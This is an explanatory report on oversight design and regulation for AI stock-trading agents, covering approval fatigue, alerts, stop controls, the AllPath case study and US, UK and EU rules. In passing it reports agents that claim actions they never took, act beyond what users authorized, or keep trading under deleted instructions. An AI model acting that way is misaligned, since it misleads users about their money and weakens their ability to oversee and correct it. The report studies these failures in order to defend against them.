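People stop noticing warnings they see too often. Hayes and colleagues describe the standard investment warning as "white noise" to many investors, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts. A warning shown once, before a user first switches on an agent, avoids this problem. If the same red box appeared every time users opened the app, they would probably have learned to ignore it by the time they wanted to turn approvals off.

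Friction also turns away people who would have managed well. In the crowdfunding trial, people who had to type extra answers were 6.2 percentage points less likely to finish, and about 10% struggled to enter them in a format the page accepted. Such trouble isn't good evidence of poor judgment about investing, since it may just reflect a small phone screen, unfamiliar wording or a shaky hand.

A broker should measure which customers a form or question turns away, as well as how many. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers, suppose 900 are ready to use an agent and 100 are not. A tedious form that drives away 15% of each group would lose 135 ready customers and stop 15 unprepared ones. A good question about the customer's own mandate might turn away 5% of the ready customers (45 people) and 60% of the unprepared ones (60 people). The FCA praises firms that record where customers get stuck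 and use the data to improve the process. One firm found misleading wording this way and changed it.

Some people who give up on a broker's official setup will find another route. When Robinhood launched its service, it advertised that customers no longer needed the "workarounds or unofficial APIs" that other brokers forced on them. Someone who leaves the official setup might go back to such a workaround, perhaps by giving an agent the password to her main account. She would then avoid the test but also lose the protection of a separate account.

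Delay is most dangerous when it stops a user from reducing her risk. If she wanted to cut a position with five times leverage on Monday morning and the app made her wait until Tuesday, a 4% fall in between would cost her a fifth of the money she had put into it. A seemingly cautious rule that delayed every change to the agent's settings would delay these reductions too.

### Which changes should be slow

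Given these drawbacks, a broker can delay changes that give the agent more power but should immediately apply changes that reduce it. The evidence doesn't show how long each step should be, so the details below are suggestions for a broker to test.

The most friction is justified when a customer first switches on an agent, because she does this only once and a day's delay does her almost no harm. The app could show a short summary of the main risks, ask three or four questions based on her mandate, and then run the agent in read-only mode for a few days. She should be able to leave at any point without a fee, and the broker shouldn't take her deposit until the agent is ready to trade.

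When a user raises a limit slightly, say from $100 to $120 per order, the app could simply show how much more the agent might lose. It could delay larger changes, such as doubling the money in the account or allowing leverage, until the next day, especially after a run of gains, when she is most likely to overestimate the agent. The app should add up increases over a month so that she can't avoid the delay by doubling the limit in small steps. If she needs to add cash to keep the broker from closing a leveraged position, the app should accept the deposit immediately but still delay any new purchases with it.

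People will often want to turn off approvals when they are tired of them, which is a poor time to make a permanent decision. The app could first offer a customer standing rules. If she still wants to turn off all approvals, it could ask for the typed loss figure, compare it with her limits and make the change the next morning. The permission could expire after a month unless she renews it. A customer about to board a long flight who only wants the agent to be able to sell shouldn't have to wait, provided she caps how much it may sell.

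The broker also shouldn't encourage her to give up this protection. Lewis Silkin reports the FCA's concern that CFD firms pressed customers to claim professional status, which removes the limits that protect retail customers. A trading app could apply gentler pressure by suggesting after every tenth approval that she "save time" by turning prompts off. The FCA found in its crypto review that some firms told customers what to enter when an answer would have disqualified them. An app that suggested a higher loss figure whenever a customer's answer didn't fit her settings would defeat the purpose of asking.

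Stopping the agent should need one tap, with no test, delay, typed reason or "are you sure?". The FCA lists friction for customers who want to leave as poor practice, and the UK government's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* describes ways such obstacles harm consumers. Someone may stop the agent by accident or in a panic and miss a good trade, but the app can deal with that afterwards by showing that the agent has stopped and offering to resume.

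Resuming has to be easy too, at least after a short pause and with the same limits. A customer who is only slightly worried will hesitate to press stop if she knows that restarting means another test and another day's wait. A full check makes more sense if the agent stopped because it hit a loss limit, or if she wants to restart it with more money.

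## Watching, stopping and correcting a running agent

A stop button only helps a user who has noticed that something is wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) catalogues ways in which agents fail their users. It distinguishes "limited visibility", where users can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do, from "insufficient control", where they can't easily pause, redirect or constrain it. A trading agent's user also has to know what remains after the agent stops, such as unfilled orders and positions bought with borrowed money.

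### Where the record comes from

The easiest way to find out what an agent did overnight is to ask it, but its answer may be wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, several of them for programmers. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users. In 10.3% of these, the agent reported an action it had not taken. Another 15.4% described agents that kept running without making progress. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail.

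The activity feed should come from the broker's order records. Robinhood lists an agent's orders in the account's activity section, where customers can monitor outside agents alongside Robinhood's own. But a list of orders doesn't show what the agent failed to do. If a user told her agent to sell a stock after a 10% fall and it never did, the feed would look the same as if the stock hadn't fallen.

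The feed should also show whether the user or an agent placed each order, and which agent. In *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases* (Alger, 2026), Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace says that agents act through access the user has already granted, so a manipulated agent's activity may look like the user's own. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, but it can be unclear who placed an order even without an attacker. Public's *Agents* help page says customers can run as many agents as they want on the same positions, so a customer with three agents who saw only "sold 10 shares" in the feed might not know which one to stop.

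Even a complete log can be hard to use. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors in a web agent's wordy record of its steps. A trading app could instead start with the account's current state next to the mandate, for example "12% in cash, you asked for at least 30%".

Users may also not realise how much they miss. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who considered more severe failures harder to notice. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one. Yet when participants were shown written scenarios, each of the 23 types of failure was familiar to at least some of them. A broker that relied on complaints to learn how its agents fail would probably miss many failures. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users could describe lapses in their own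 oversight but might not recognise them as they happened. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that an app that leaves users to check whenever they like gives them no guidance on when to do so.

### One operator and one agent

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of supervising a trading agent day to day. The AllPath agent traded US stocks and options in a paper account, which uses live prices and imaginary money. Zhang, the paper's first author, was the agent's only operator.

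Each AllPath strategy is a text file containing the reason for holding an asset, rules for buying and selling it, a setting for whether orders need approval, and a status such as "draft" or "active". During market hours, ordinary code without AI compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night, a language model reviews the day and can propose changes to the reasons and rules. The model can't place orders, and the code rejects any proposal to change the approval setting or the status, so the agent can't give itself more freedom.

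From 11 to 27 August 2026, every change from the nightly review waited for the operator's decision. The operator accepted four and vetoed two. One accepted change repaired a limit that had never worked, a mistake the agent found itself. The strategy for Nvidia allowed certain purchases only while the holding was below "12", meaning 12% of the account, but the software measured holdings as decimals, so 12 meant 1,200%.

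Both vetoed proposals had passed every automatic check. Chip stocks had risen far above the prices at which the strategies planned to buy, so the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. The operator thought the rise was part of a cycle and that prices would come back down, though they recorded this reason about two to three weeks after the vetoes. No check could have applied this belief, because it appeared nowhere in the proposals. After a veto like this, an app could ask for the reason and offer to add it to the mandate. Zhang doesn't report returns, so it is unclear whether the vetoes were good decisions.

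The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on these six proposals, and one waited more than three days over a weekend. Delays this long are fine for a change of strategy but far too slow for many orders.

Zhang then changed one setting so that, from the evening of 27 August to 2 October, AllPath applied the nightly changes without asking, as long as they passed the checks. It made 56 changes, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. These changes added 19 rules, 11 of which the operator later removed, after a median of eight days. Zhang interprets this as oversight happening later instead of disappearing.

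The 11 removals represent fewer than 11 separate discoveries, because on 31 August the agent added the same exit rule to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed it from all four. The operator may also have removed rules for reasons other than a fault. The agent edited 67 conditions in existing rules, and the operator never changed any of them back. The edits may have been better than the additions, or the operator may have missed them, since a changed number in an old rule is harder to spot than a new rule.

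Eight days is also a long time to leave a bad rule running. A rule that bought $100 of a stock every trading day would make five or six purchases before the operator removed it.

### When every page looks normal

AllPath's code monitored only active strategies, and for several days all four of the operator's live strategies were still marked as drafts. Their stop-losses couldn't have sold anything, but every page displayed them as usual. The automatic checks missed the problem because they examined orders and changes, and there were none to examine. The operator eventually found it by hand.

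Zhang fixed this by putting a permanent "not monitored" badge on such strategies wherever they appear. AllPath also now shows how long ago the code last checked prices, or that monitoring has paused because the market is closed. Public's *Changelog* (2026) describes a similar improvement from April, when the app began to show whether the customer or the system had paused an agent. Public notifies customers that an agent has skipped a run only if they request it. This notice should be on by default for agents responsible for selling in a falling market.

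Another AllPath page showed the time an order was submitted as if it were the time of the trade. The operator believed an order had gone through at 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, but it didn't go through until 9:34 the next morning. A person who thinks she has already sold a stock won't worry about bad news that evening. AllPath now labels the two times separately. If confirmation takes too long, it replaces "fill pending" with "status unconfirmed".

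The third error was a broker's reply that reported success but contained no order number. AllPath recorded five orders as submitted although they had never existed. Each order came from a rule that could fire only once, so AllPath also used up those five rules. The operator caught this by reading the journal. If one of the orders had been a stop-loss, the user would have lost her protection while the app showed the order as submitted. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

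Approval screens can go out of date too. AllPath's approval cards therefore show the price that triggered an order, the current price and the difference between them. In Zhang's demonstration, a rule to buy $2,000 of AMD shares below $155 triggers an order at $154.62, but by the time the card is open the price is $164.15, 6.2% higher. Approving the order then would mean paying more than the rule allows. In milder cases recorded in the agent's own notes, approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes and a purchase meant for below $1,030 went through at $1,034. A broker could prevent this by making the rule's price a limit on the order, though some orders would then never go through.

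This is the experience of one person who was trading imaginary money, had helped build the system and knew where to look. A retail investor might never read the journal, and could have left the stop-losses inactive for months. Real losses could make someone more vigilant, or more inclined to overrule good decisions in a panic. The two periods also came one after the other, in different markets, so comparing them can't establish whether automatic approval was more dangerous. The display errors are better evidence, because a page that labels a submitted trade as completed would mislead almost anyone.

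### Which alerts to send

Robinhood alerts users to every trade, and Public alerts them to every transaction, transfer and error. These alerts reach users who would otherwise forget to check. But an agent that makes 20 trades a day would generate 100 alerts in a trading week, and the alert for a faulty trade would look like all the others.

Professionals ignore frequent messages too. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes 97 automated emails that identified the error and went to staff before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

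Alerts can also prompt trading, as messages about price moves did in the UK regulator's trial. Nobody has measured whether an agent's trade alerts do the same, but "Your agent bought Company F, up 4% since!" resembles the messages in that trial. A more useful alert for oversight would be "Your agent bought $150 of Company F. Chip stocks are now 27% of this account, and your limit is 30%." It also gives the user less reason to trade on a price move. Tapping the alert should open the agent's record, with a stop button, instead of an order form.

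A daily summary can reveal a pattern that separate alerts hide, such as six small purchases of the same stock, but it may arrive hours too late. An alert for exceptions arrives sooner and is easier to notice because it is rare, but someone has to think of the exception beforehand. Before the incident, nobody at AllPath had thought to set up an alert for inactive stop-losses.

If the app sends only exception alerts, silence can mean that all is well or that the alerts have stopped working. Until a fix in May 2026, Public's notifications could fail without anyone knowing. A summary at a fixed time helps because a user who expects one at 6 p.m. may notice when it doesn't come.

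A reasonable arrangement would be to alert users to every trade in the first few weeks, then send a daily summary and immediate alerts for exceptions. The exceptions should include rejected orders, limits reached, any new use of leverage, a stop-loss that isn't active and an agent that has stopped responding. The broker's servers should send these alerts, since a crashed agent can't. This arrangement hasn't been tested on investors.

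The broker should also record whether the user opens the summaries. Robinhood's terms for employees who tested its in-app agent treat a notice as received once the company sends or posts it, even if the employee never opens it. That may be enough legally, but a user can't oversee the agent through messages she hasn't read. If she hasn't opened a summary for two weeks, the app could pause new purchases and leave her stop-losses running. Some users would open the summary only to end the pause, but others might realize they had forgotten about the agent.

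### What stopping leaves open

Under the same employee terms, disabling the agent prevents new instructions but doesn't cancel or reverse an order that Robinhood has already received. Customers' contracts may differ, but Robinhood's customer help page *Cancel or replace an order* also describes customers cancelling each pending order themselves before it goes through.

Suppose an agent has placed an order, valid for a month, to buy $400 of a stock if it falls by 5%. The user loses confidence in the agent on Monday and disconnects it. This does not cancel the order, so when the stock falls by 5% on Thursday, she buys $400 of it even though she thought she had stopped the agent.

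Disconnecting an agent can also remove protection. A disconnected agent can no longer use the tool Robinhood gives agents for cancelling orders. A stop-loss order held by the broker stays in place, but if the agent was only watching the price with an instruction to sell after a 10% fall, that protection ends. The user may have thought of both as "my stop-loss". The difference matters most with leverage, because at five times leverage a 10% fall costs the user half the money they put in.

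The app should therefore stop the agent at the first tap and then show what is left:

| Still open | What the app should do |
|---|---|
| Unfilled purchases | Cancel them automatically and list them |
| Stop-losses held by the broker | Keep them and show their prices |
| Exit rules that only the agent was watching | Warn that they are off and offer to replace them with orders at the broker |
| Leveraged positions | Show the size, the loss so far and the price at which the broker would close them |
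| Other holdings | Keep them unless the user chooses to sell |

When a user stops the agent, the app should keep stop-losses and unfilled purchases that close short positions, because these orders reduce risk. A single "cancel all orders" button would be a mistake because it would cancel them too. Selling everything automatically would also be a mistake, since a user who stops the agent out of mild suspicion might end up with a tax bill and losses on thinly traded assets.

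Public lets customers pause an agent, which keeps its setup, or delete it, and describes both as instant. Changes to an agent's conditions or amounts take effect on its next run, so a customer worried about what her agent is doing now should pause it before editing.

She should also avoid asking a malfunctioning agent to repair the damage. While Knight's system was still sending orders, its staff removed the new software from seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the faulty old code there too and made the problem worse. Similarly, an agent that has misread its mandate could misread "undo everything you did today" and place another round of orders.

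### Three in the morning

Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* points out that Robinhood's agents can trade cryptocurrency around the clock, so they can trade while the user sleeps. Loops aren't available yet, but an outside agent may have its own scheduler.

Suppose a user has $2,000 in an agentic account with approvals turned off. Before bed, she tells her agent to buy $100 of a token whenever its price is down 2% or more on the day, which is close to one of Robinhood's sample instructions. At 3:00 a.m. the token reaches that level. The agent checks every five minutes, finds the condition still true and buys again each time. Its twentieth purchase, at 4:35, uses up the $2,000.

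Meanwhile the token keeps falling, by 0.5% of its 3:00 price every five minutes, until it has lost 20%. The user wakes at 7:00. Ignoring trading costs, her loss depends on which control she had:

| Control | What happens before 7:00 | Loss at 7:00 |
|---|---|---|
| A notification for every trade | Twenty alerts arrive on a silenced phone | About $320 |
| A disconnect button | Nobody presses it | About $320 |
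| A 5% daily loss limit that blocks new orders | It takes effect at 4:40, after the agent has spent everything | About $320 |
| The same limit, but it also sells | It sells at 4:40 | About $110 |
| A $200 daily cap on purchases | It blocks the third purchase at 3:10 | About $40 |
| Approval of every purchase | The first request gets no answer and expires | Nothing |

The loss limit works poorly here because the agent is still buying as the price falls, so the loss grows slowly at first. The purchase cap can take effect before there is any loss. Requiring approval once purchases exceed $200 in a day would work just as well, since a sleeping user would not approve the third purchase.

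The ranking changes if the agent fails to sell. Suppose it holds a leveraged position, has instructions to sell after a 4% fall, and crashes before it can do so. A purchase cap wouldn't help, trade notifications wouldn't be sent because there would be no trade, and an approval requirement could only delay a sale. A stop-loss held by the broker would usually still limit the loss. AllPath had a milder version of this problem when software it depended on went missing. It sold some shares but then failed for two and a half hours to close the related options.

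AllPath also had an emergency brake: if the account had fallen far enough from its peak, the nightly strategy changes would have needed the operator's approval again. The brake never took effect, so Zhang couldn't test it under real conditions. It would also have been little use at 3 a.m., because it limited changes to the strategies and did not halt trading under the existing rules.

Being awake isn't always enough either. Knight's senior staff saw unusual positions building up when the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to any system that could block orders. Its monitoring screen didn't display limits or send alerts, so staff had to know the limits already. A retail user watching a live feed of her running profit or loss is in a similar position if the feed doesn't show her limits and the broker's server doesn't enforce them.

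### The next morning

At 7:00 the user has 20 notifications, no cash and about $1,680 worth of a token. The app could show the purchases as one event, with the instruction that caused them and a button to sell them all at the current price. Whether she should sell depends on whether she wants to own this much of the token now. Hoping to get back to $2,000 is a poor reason to keep it.

She also has to correct the instruction, perhaps by adding "at most once a day", and make sure the agent has dropped the old version. Robinhood's employee terms let testers view or correct the agent's memory by asking the agent. This relies on the same system that misinterpreted her instruction, and the DX user whose agent kept trading under a deleted strategy shows how that can go wrong. AllPath's operator can read and edit its memory files directly, and the system saves every version of a strategy. A broker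 could keep each version of the mandate and let the user restore an earlier one.

If she thinks the agent broke her instructions, she may try to complain in its chat window. But according to Robinhood's employee terms, the agent doesn't log complaints or pass them on. The app should instead put a "report a problem" button next to each order and attach the broker's records to the report. Those records should include the mandate as it stood at 3:00 a.m., because she may have rewritten it before complaining.

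## What financial regulators require

If an AI agent misreads a customer's instruction and loses her money, she may expect the broker to compensate her. In the United States, her claim depends largely on whether the broker recommended the trade. That question matters less under British rules and takes a different form under European ones. None of the three jurisdictions appears to have a binding financial rule specifically for trading agents, so regulators apply rules they wrote for human advisers and ordinary trading apps.

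### When a US broker recommends a trade

Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account. The broker must consider the risks and costs, have good reason to think the recommendation suits that customer, and make sure a series of recommended trades isn't excessive. A broker that only carries out the customer's own orders still has to seek a good price and keep records, but it doesn't have to consider whether the trade is wise.

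A recommendation has no fixed definition. The SEC considers whether a message could reasonably be seen as a call to action and would influence someone to trade a particular security. The more closely the message fits one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. A search tool that lists every stock with a dividend yield above 3% usually doesn't count, while a message telling a customer that she owns too few chip stocks and should buy a certain one usually does. An agent's approval prompt names a stock and an amount, often after the agent has read the customer's holdings, so it looks much more like the message than the search tool. It is harder to tell whether the broker or someone else is making the recommendation.

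Robinhood's disclosures treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, according to a July 2026 analysis by Husch Blackwell lawyers on LexBlog. On this view, a broker that hosts an agent isn't giving advice. The argument is fairly strong for outside agents, because the customer chose the AI company and the broker may never see her conversation with the model. It is weaker for the built-in agents, because Robinhood selects the models, runs them in its own app and offers one of them free. A customer could reasonably think that Robinhood is recommending the stocks these agents propose. The disclosures can't settle whether Robinhood is giving advice, because US securities law voids contract terms that waive a firm's duties under that law.

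A broker can also make a recommendation before an agent makes any trades. A general advertisement for agentic accounts probably isn't a recommendation, but a message to a particular customer that her savings would do better in such an account might be.

Turning approvals off could create another problem for the broker. US brokers can give advice without following the rules for investment advisers only if the advice is incidental to their brokerage business and they charge no special fee for it. In 2019 the SEC said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account is generally more than incidental. If an agent's decisions are legally the broker's, letting the agent trade freely without approval closely resembles unlimited discretion. The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unresolved whether such agents give investment advice at all, and whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform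 or a company that licenses the agent. They think the SEC may decide case by case, with years of litigation.

An April 2026 statement by SEC staff gives some idea of when they might treat websites and apps for trading crypto assets that count as securities as brokers. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) describes 12 conditions under which the staff won't object if such an interface operates without registering. The interface must have no discretion over trades and can't accept payment for order flow, and the relief doesn't cover interfaces that recommend investments. According to Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026), the risk of counting as a broker depends on conduct, including whether the interface steers its users.

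An agent that chooses what to buy would fail the condition on discretion, while one that buys a named stock for a fixed amount at a fixed price might come closer to meeting it. But the statement doesn't cover agentic accounts at stockbrokers, and Pillsbury describes it as an interim enforcement position that expires after five years.

### A withdrawn proposal and 13 questions

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of "predictive data analytics", broadly meaning technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, then eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests first. The rule would have applied whether or not the broker made a recommendation, so it could have covered a notification that was designed to increase trading but recommended no particular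 stock. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include a spreadsheet.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others, so it never took effect. It would have addressed only some of the problems with trading agents. A broker that made a model the default because it traded more often would have had to address a conflict of interest. But a model's misreading of a user's instruction to "keep it fairly cautious" might have involved no conflict, and an agent supplied by another company might not have counted as the broker's technology.

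On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC to return to the issues behind the proposal. Their letter, published by Bill Foster's office (2026), lists seven names. The press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), adds an eighth, Brittany Pettersen.

The letter contains 13 questions, and the fifth is the most relevant to interface design. In it, the members asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size; procedures for approving trades; transaction logs; a process for disputes; or restrictions on the customer data that models can read. They next asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent. Other questions concerned the liability of AI developers, when an agent or its developer has to register, and whether the SEC had formally approved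 any platform before launch.

The members asked for written answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai found no public response by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. An answer would have clarified the SEC's position, but the letter itself places no duty on brokers.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the AI tools they deploy, and that the SEC won't dictate which models they use (Regulatory Compliance Watch, *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps*). This general position seems to cover a broker's built-in agent, but it is less clear that a broker "deploys" an agent the customer connects. The question may come up in inspections sooner than in a new rule. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the SEC's examiners plan fresh reviews of brokers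 under Regulation Best Interest.

### FINRA's warnings

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business under Rule 3110. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that existing rules apply when firms use AI. It also warns that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user authorized or intended, and reason in ways that are hard to trace afterwards.

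The report suggests, but does not require, that firms consider where to involve a human, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later post on agents by Ruppert, listed "trade execution agents" among the types that firms were exploring and stated that the post created no new requirements.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, gives more specific advice. The suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The last practice would rule out trading agents if taken literally, but FINRA was probably thinking mainly of agents that firms use for their own work, such as summarising documents. A built-in trading agent only partly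 fits that description, because the firm supplies it but it trades with the customer's money. The advice doesn't ban such an agent, but after a serious loss a broker might have to explain to FINRA why it gave the agent this access and what protections it used instead.

In the US, the SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. These controls mainly protect the firm and the market. If an agent spends a customer's whole $2,000 on one company in twenty purchases of $100, the controls may not stop it, because she has the money to pay and each order is small. The rule does not require a broker to offer her a 20% cap on any one stock.

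### The UK's Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty can apply even when a firm gives no advice. Firms must communicate in a way customers are likely to understand and, where appropriate, test important communications beforehand and monitor how well they work.

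For a trading agent, this means publishing accurate terms isn't enough. Suppose a broker tests its disconnect screen on 200 customers and 120 think the button also sells their shares. The broker would have good reason to rewrite the screen, even if its terms describe the button correctly. The Duty sets no pass mark for such a test and, unlike the UK's cryptocurrency rules, doesn't require each customer to pass one. The Duty also requires firms to avoid unreasonable barriers to support, so an agent that takes one tap to start and a phone call to stop would be hard to defend.

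The duty to avoid foreseeable harm might also cover customers who understand their agent but still approve its faulty orders. A broker that relied only on approval prompts would find it hard to argue that the same problem in trading was unforeseeable, given Anthropic's findings on coding agents. The FCA has not announced this interpretation.

Several publications in 2026 dealt with agents more directly. The FCA's board commissioned *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) to examine how AI could change retail finance. Mills describes five roles for the human, from operating an AI tool to observing it. A customer who approves each trade is an "approver", and she becomes an "observer" when she turns approvals off. He concludes that the overall framework "remains sound", although accountability becomes harder to trace as agents do more. In *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, Grant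 Thornton is less confident about the observer role, where firms may struggle to show what outcomes their customers got.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the review's plans for agents that manage money. Customers would give an agent clearly limited authority, which they could withdraw and firms could verify. Current ways of recording consent don't suit this because they are too closely tied to approval at a single moment. Firms would also need records of what each agent did and which mandate was in force at the time.

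The review also predicts that firms will insist on human approval as long as liability is unclear. This gives brokers a reason to use approval prompts besides catching mistakes. If a customer taps "approve" without reading, the prompt hasn't protected her, but the broker has a record that she agreed.

In November, the FCA set out its expectations of firms on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an AI system even if another company built it. Firms should know how much autonomy the system has and be able to control its risks in real time. They should also prepare for customers who bring their own agents by working out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong.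 The regulator also thinks agents need clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

UK law requires companies to be authorised before they manage other people's investments at their own discretion. A company whose AI agent chooses and places trades for UK customers may therefore need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) said in July that the FCA would, within three to six months, review which activities need authorisation.

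The FCA and the UK regulators for competition, data protection and communications work together on agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November, the DRCF wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that launch these agents (DRCF, 2026), but neither document creates new rules.

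### EU rules on advice, sales and AI

The EU investment law known as MiFID II requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to carry out a suitability test. The firm has to ask about the customer's knowledge and experience, goals, risk tolerance, and ability to bear losses. It can then recommend or make only investments that suit her. Portfolio management means managing investments at the firm's discretion under a client's mandate, which is close to what a broker's own agent does when it trades without approval. A firm that automates the service remains fully responsible for the test.

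A customer who places her own orders gets less protection than one whose portfolio is managed for her. For complex products, the broker checks only whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and it can let her continue after a warning. For ordinary listed shares that she buys on her own initiative, it may not have to check anything. A broker that supplies an AI agent must check whether she can afford to lose the money if the law treats the agent's orders as portfolio management. It doesn't have to check this if she uses an outside agent and the law treats that agent's orders as hers.

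A 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance has applied through national laws since 19 June 2026. When a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can ask for human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Customers can use this right to have a person explain the service, but not to have a person review the agent's trades.

The directive also prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate people when they enter into a contract. Its examples include making one choice more prominent, repeatedly asking about a choice the customer has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A setup page with a large green "trade freely" button and a faint grey "ask me first" link could well break this rule. But when a contract leads to a series of transactions, these provisions cover only the initial agreement. They therefore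 apply much more clearly to the page where a customer opens an agentic account than to later approval prompts, where she would have to rely on the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the idea of meaningful oversight, but it doesn't normally apply to trading agents. It requires designers of a high-risk system to make sure that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. The only financial uses on the Act's high-risk list are assessing people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. A broker can still use Article 14 as a voluntary checklist. The Act's ban on manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm does apply to trading agents, though an honest mistake wouldn't violate it.

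### Who pays for a bad order

Suppose an agent buys $480 of airline stock for a customer who never wanted airlines, and the stock falls by half. Her best claim against the broker would be that she had put airlines on a list of forbidden assets and the broker's server didn't block the purchase. That failure would be in the broker's own system, and the broker's records should show it.

If a customer types "no airlines" only into an outside agent's chat and the agent buys airline shares anyway, the broker could argue that it carried out a valid order. The customer could try to claim against the AI company, but that company's terms probably limit its liability, and it may not be a regulated adviser. In the UK, the customer could also lose access to the Financial Ombudsman, which handles complaints about authorised firms. Mills found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such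 as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few know that the formal routes to compensation won't apply.

The outcome is hardest to predict when the broker's built-in agent ignores the same instruction. US customers usually have to take disputes with their broker to arbitration. Arbitrators often don't give detailed reasons for their decisions, so even a customer who won might not set a precedent for others.

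Some trades can also create liability to people other than the customer. US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they go through. An agent might place and cancel orders in this pattern without anyone planning it. The Husch Blackwell lawyers note that customers assume all risk under Robinhood's terms, which suggests that the customer would be responsible. But they consider it unclear who would have the intent the law requires.

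The table shows which of these measures actually bind firms in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Best Interest (US) | Binding | Brokers that recommend a trade, strategy or account |
| Market access rule (US) | Binding | Brokers with direct access to an exchange |
| FINRA Rule 3110 (US) | Binding | FINRA's member firms |
| FINRA's reports on agents (US) | Guidance | Member firms, which can choose other safeguards |
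| 2023 SEC proposal (US) | Withdrawn in June 2025 | Nobody |
| House Democrats' letter (US) | Request, apparently unanswered | The SEC, if it chooses to reply |
| Consumer Duty (UK) | Binding | Firms that the FCA regulates |
| FCA's page on agents (UK) | Guidance on existing rules | Regulated firms, AI companies and social media platforms |
| MiFID II suitability test (EU) | Binding through national law | Firms that advise customers or manage portfolios |
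| 2023 distance-selling directive (EU) | Binding through national law | Firms that sell financial services to consumers at a distance |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Adopted, but doesn't normally cover trading agents | Companies that provide high-risk systems |

### Whether existing duties are enough

The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI, arguing that flexible rules suit a fast-moving technology better than detailed ones. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) also warns against introducing rules or guidance on agents too early. Its members would bear the cost of new rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue gives its argument some independent support. A regulator trying to protect investors might well start by requiring approval of every order. Brokers would then have to send customers dozens of prompts that many would stop reading, and would need permission to use a better design.

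Supporters of new rules argue that existing duties assume customers make their own decisions. The consumer group Which? warns that the standard of caution the law expects of consumers may become obsolete when they are no longer the main actors. The House Democrats are similarly concerned that investors may unknowingly lose some of the protections they expect from a registered broker when an outside agent makes the decisions. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, takes a middle position. Its members want targeted clarification of how existing frameworks apply, particularly where unregulated technology companies are involved.

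The argument that existing duties are enough is stronger in the UK than in the US. The FCA can already ask a broker whether customers understand the agent and whether its design causes foreseeable harm, without first deciding who gave the advice. In the US, a broker may have little duty to protect a customer from bad decisions if the agent's proposals don't count as the broker's recommendations. The EU's suitability test leaves a similar gap for outside agents.

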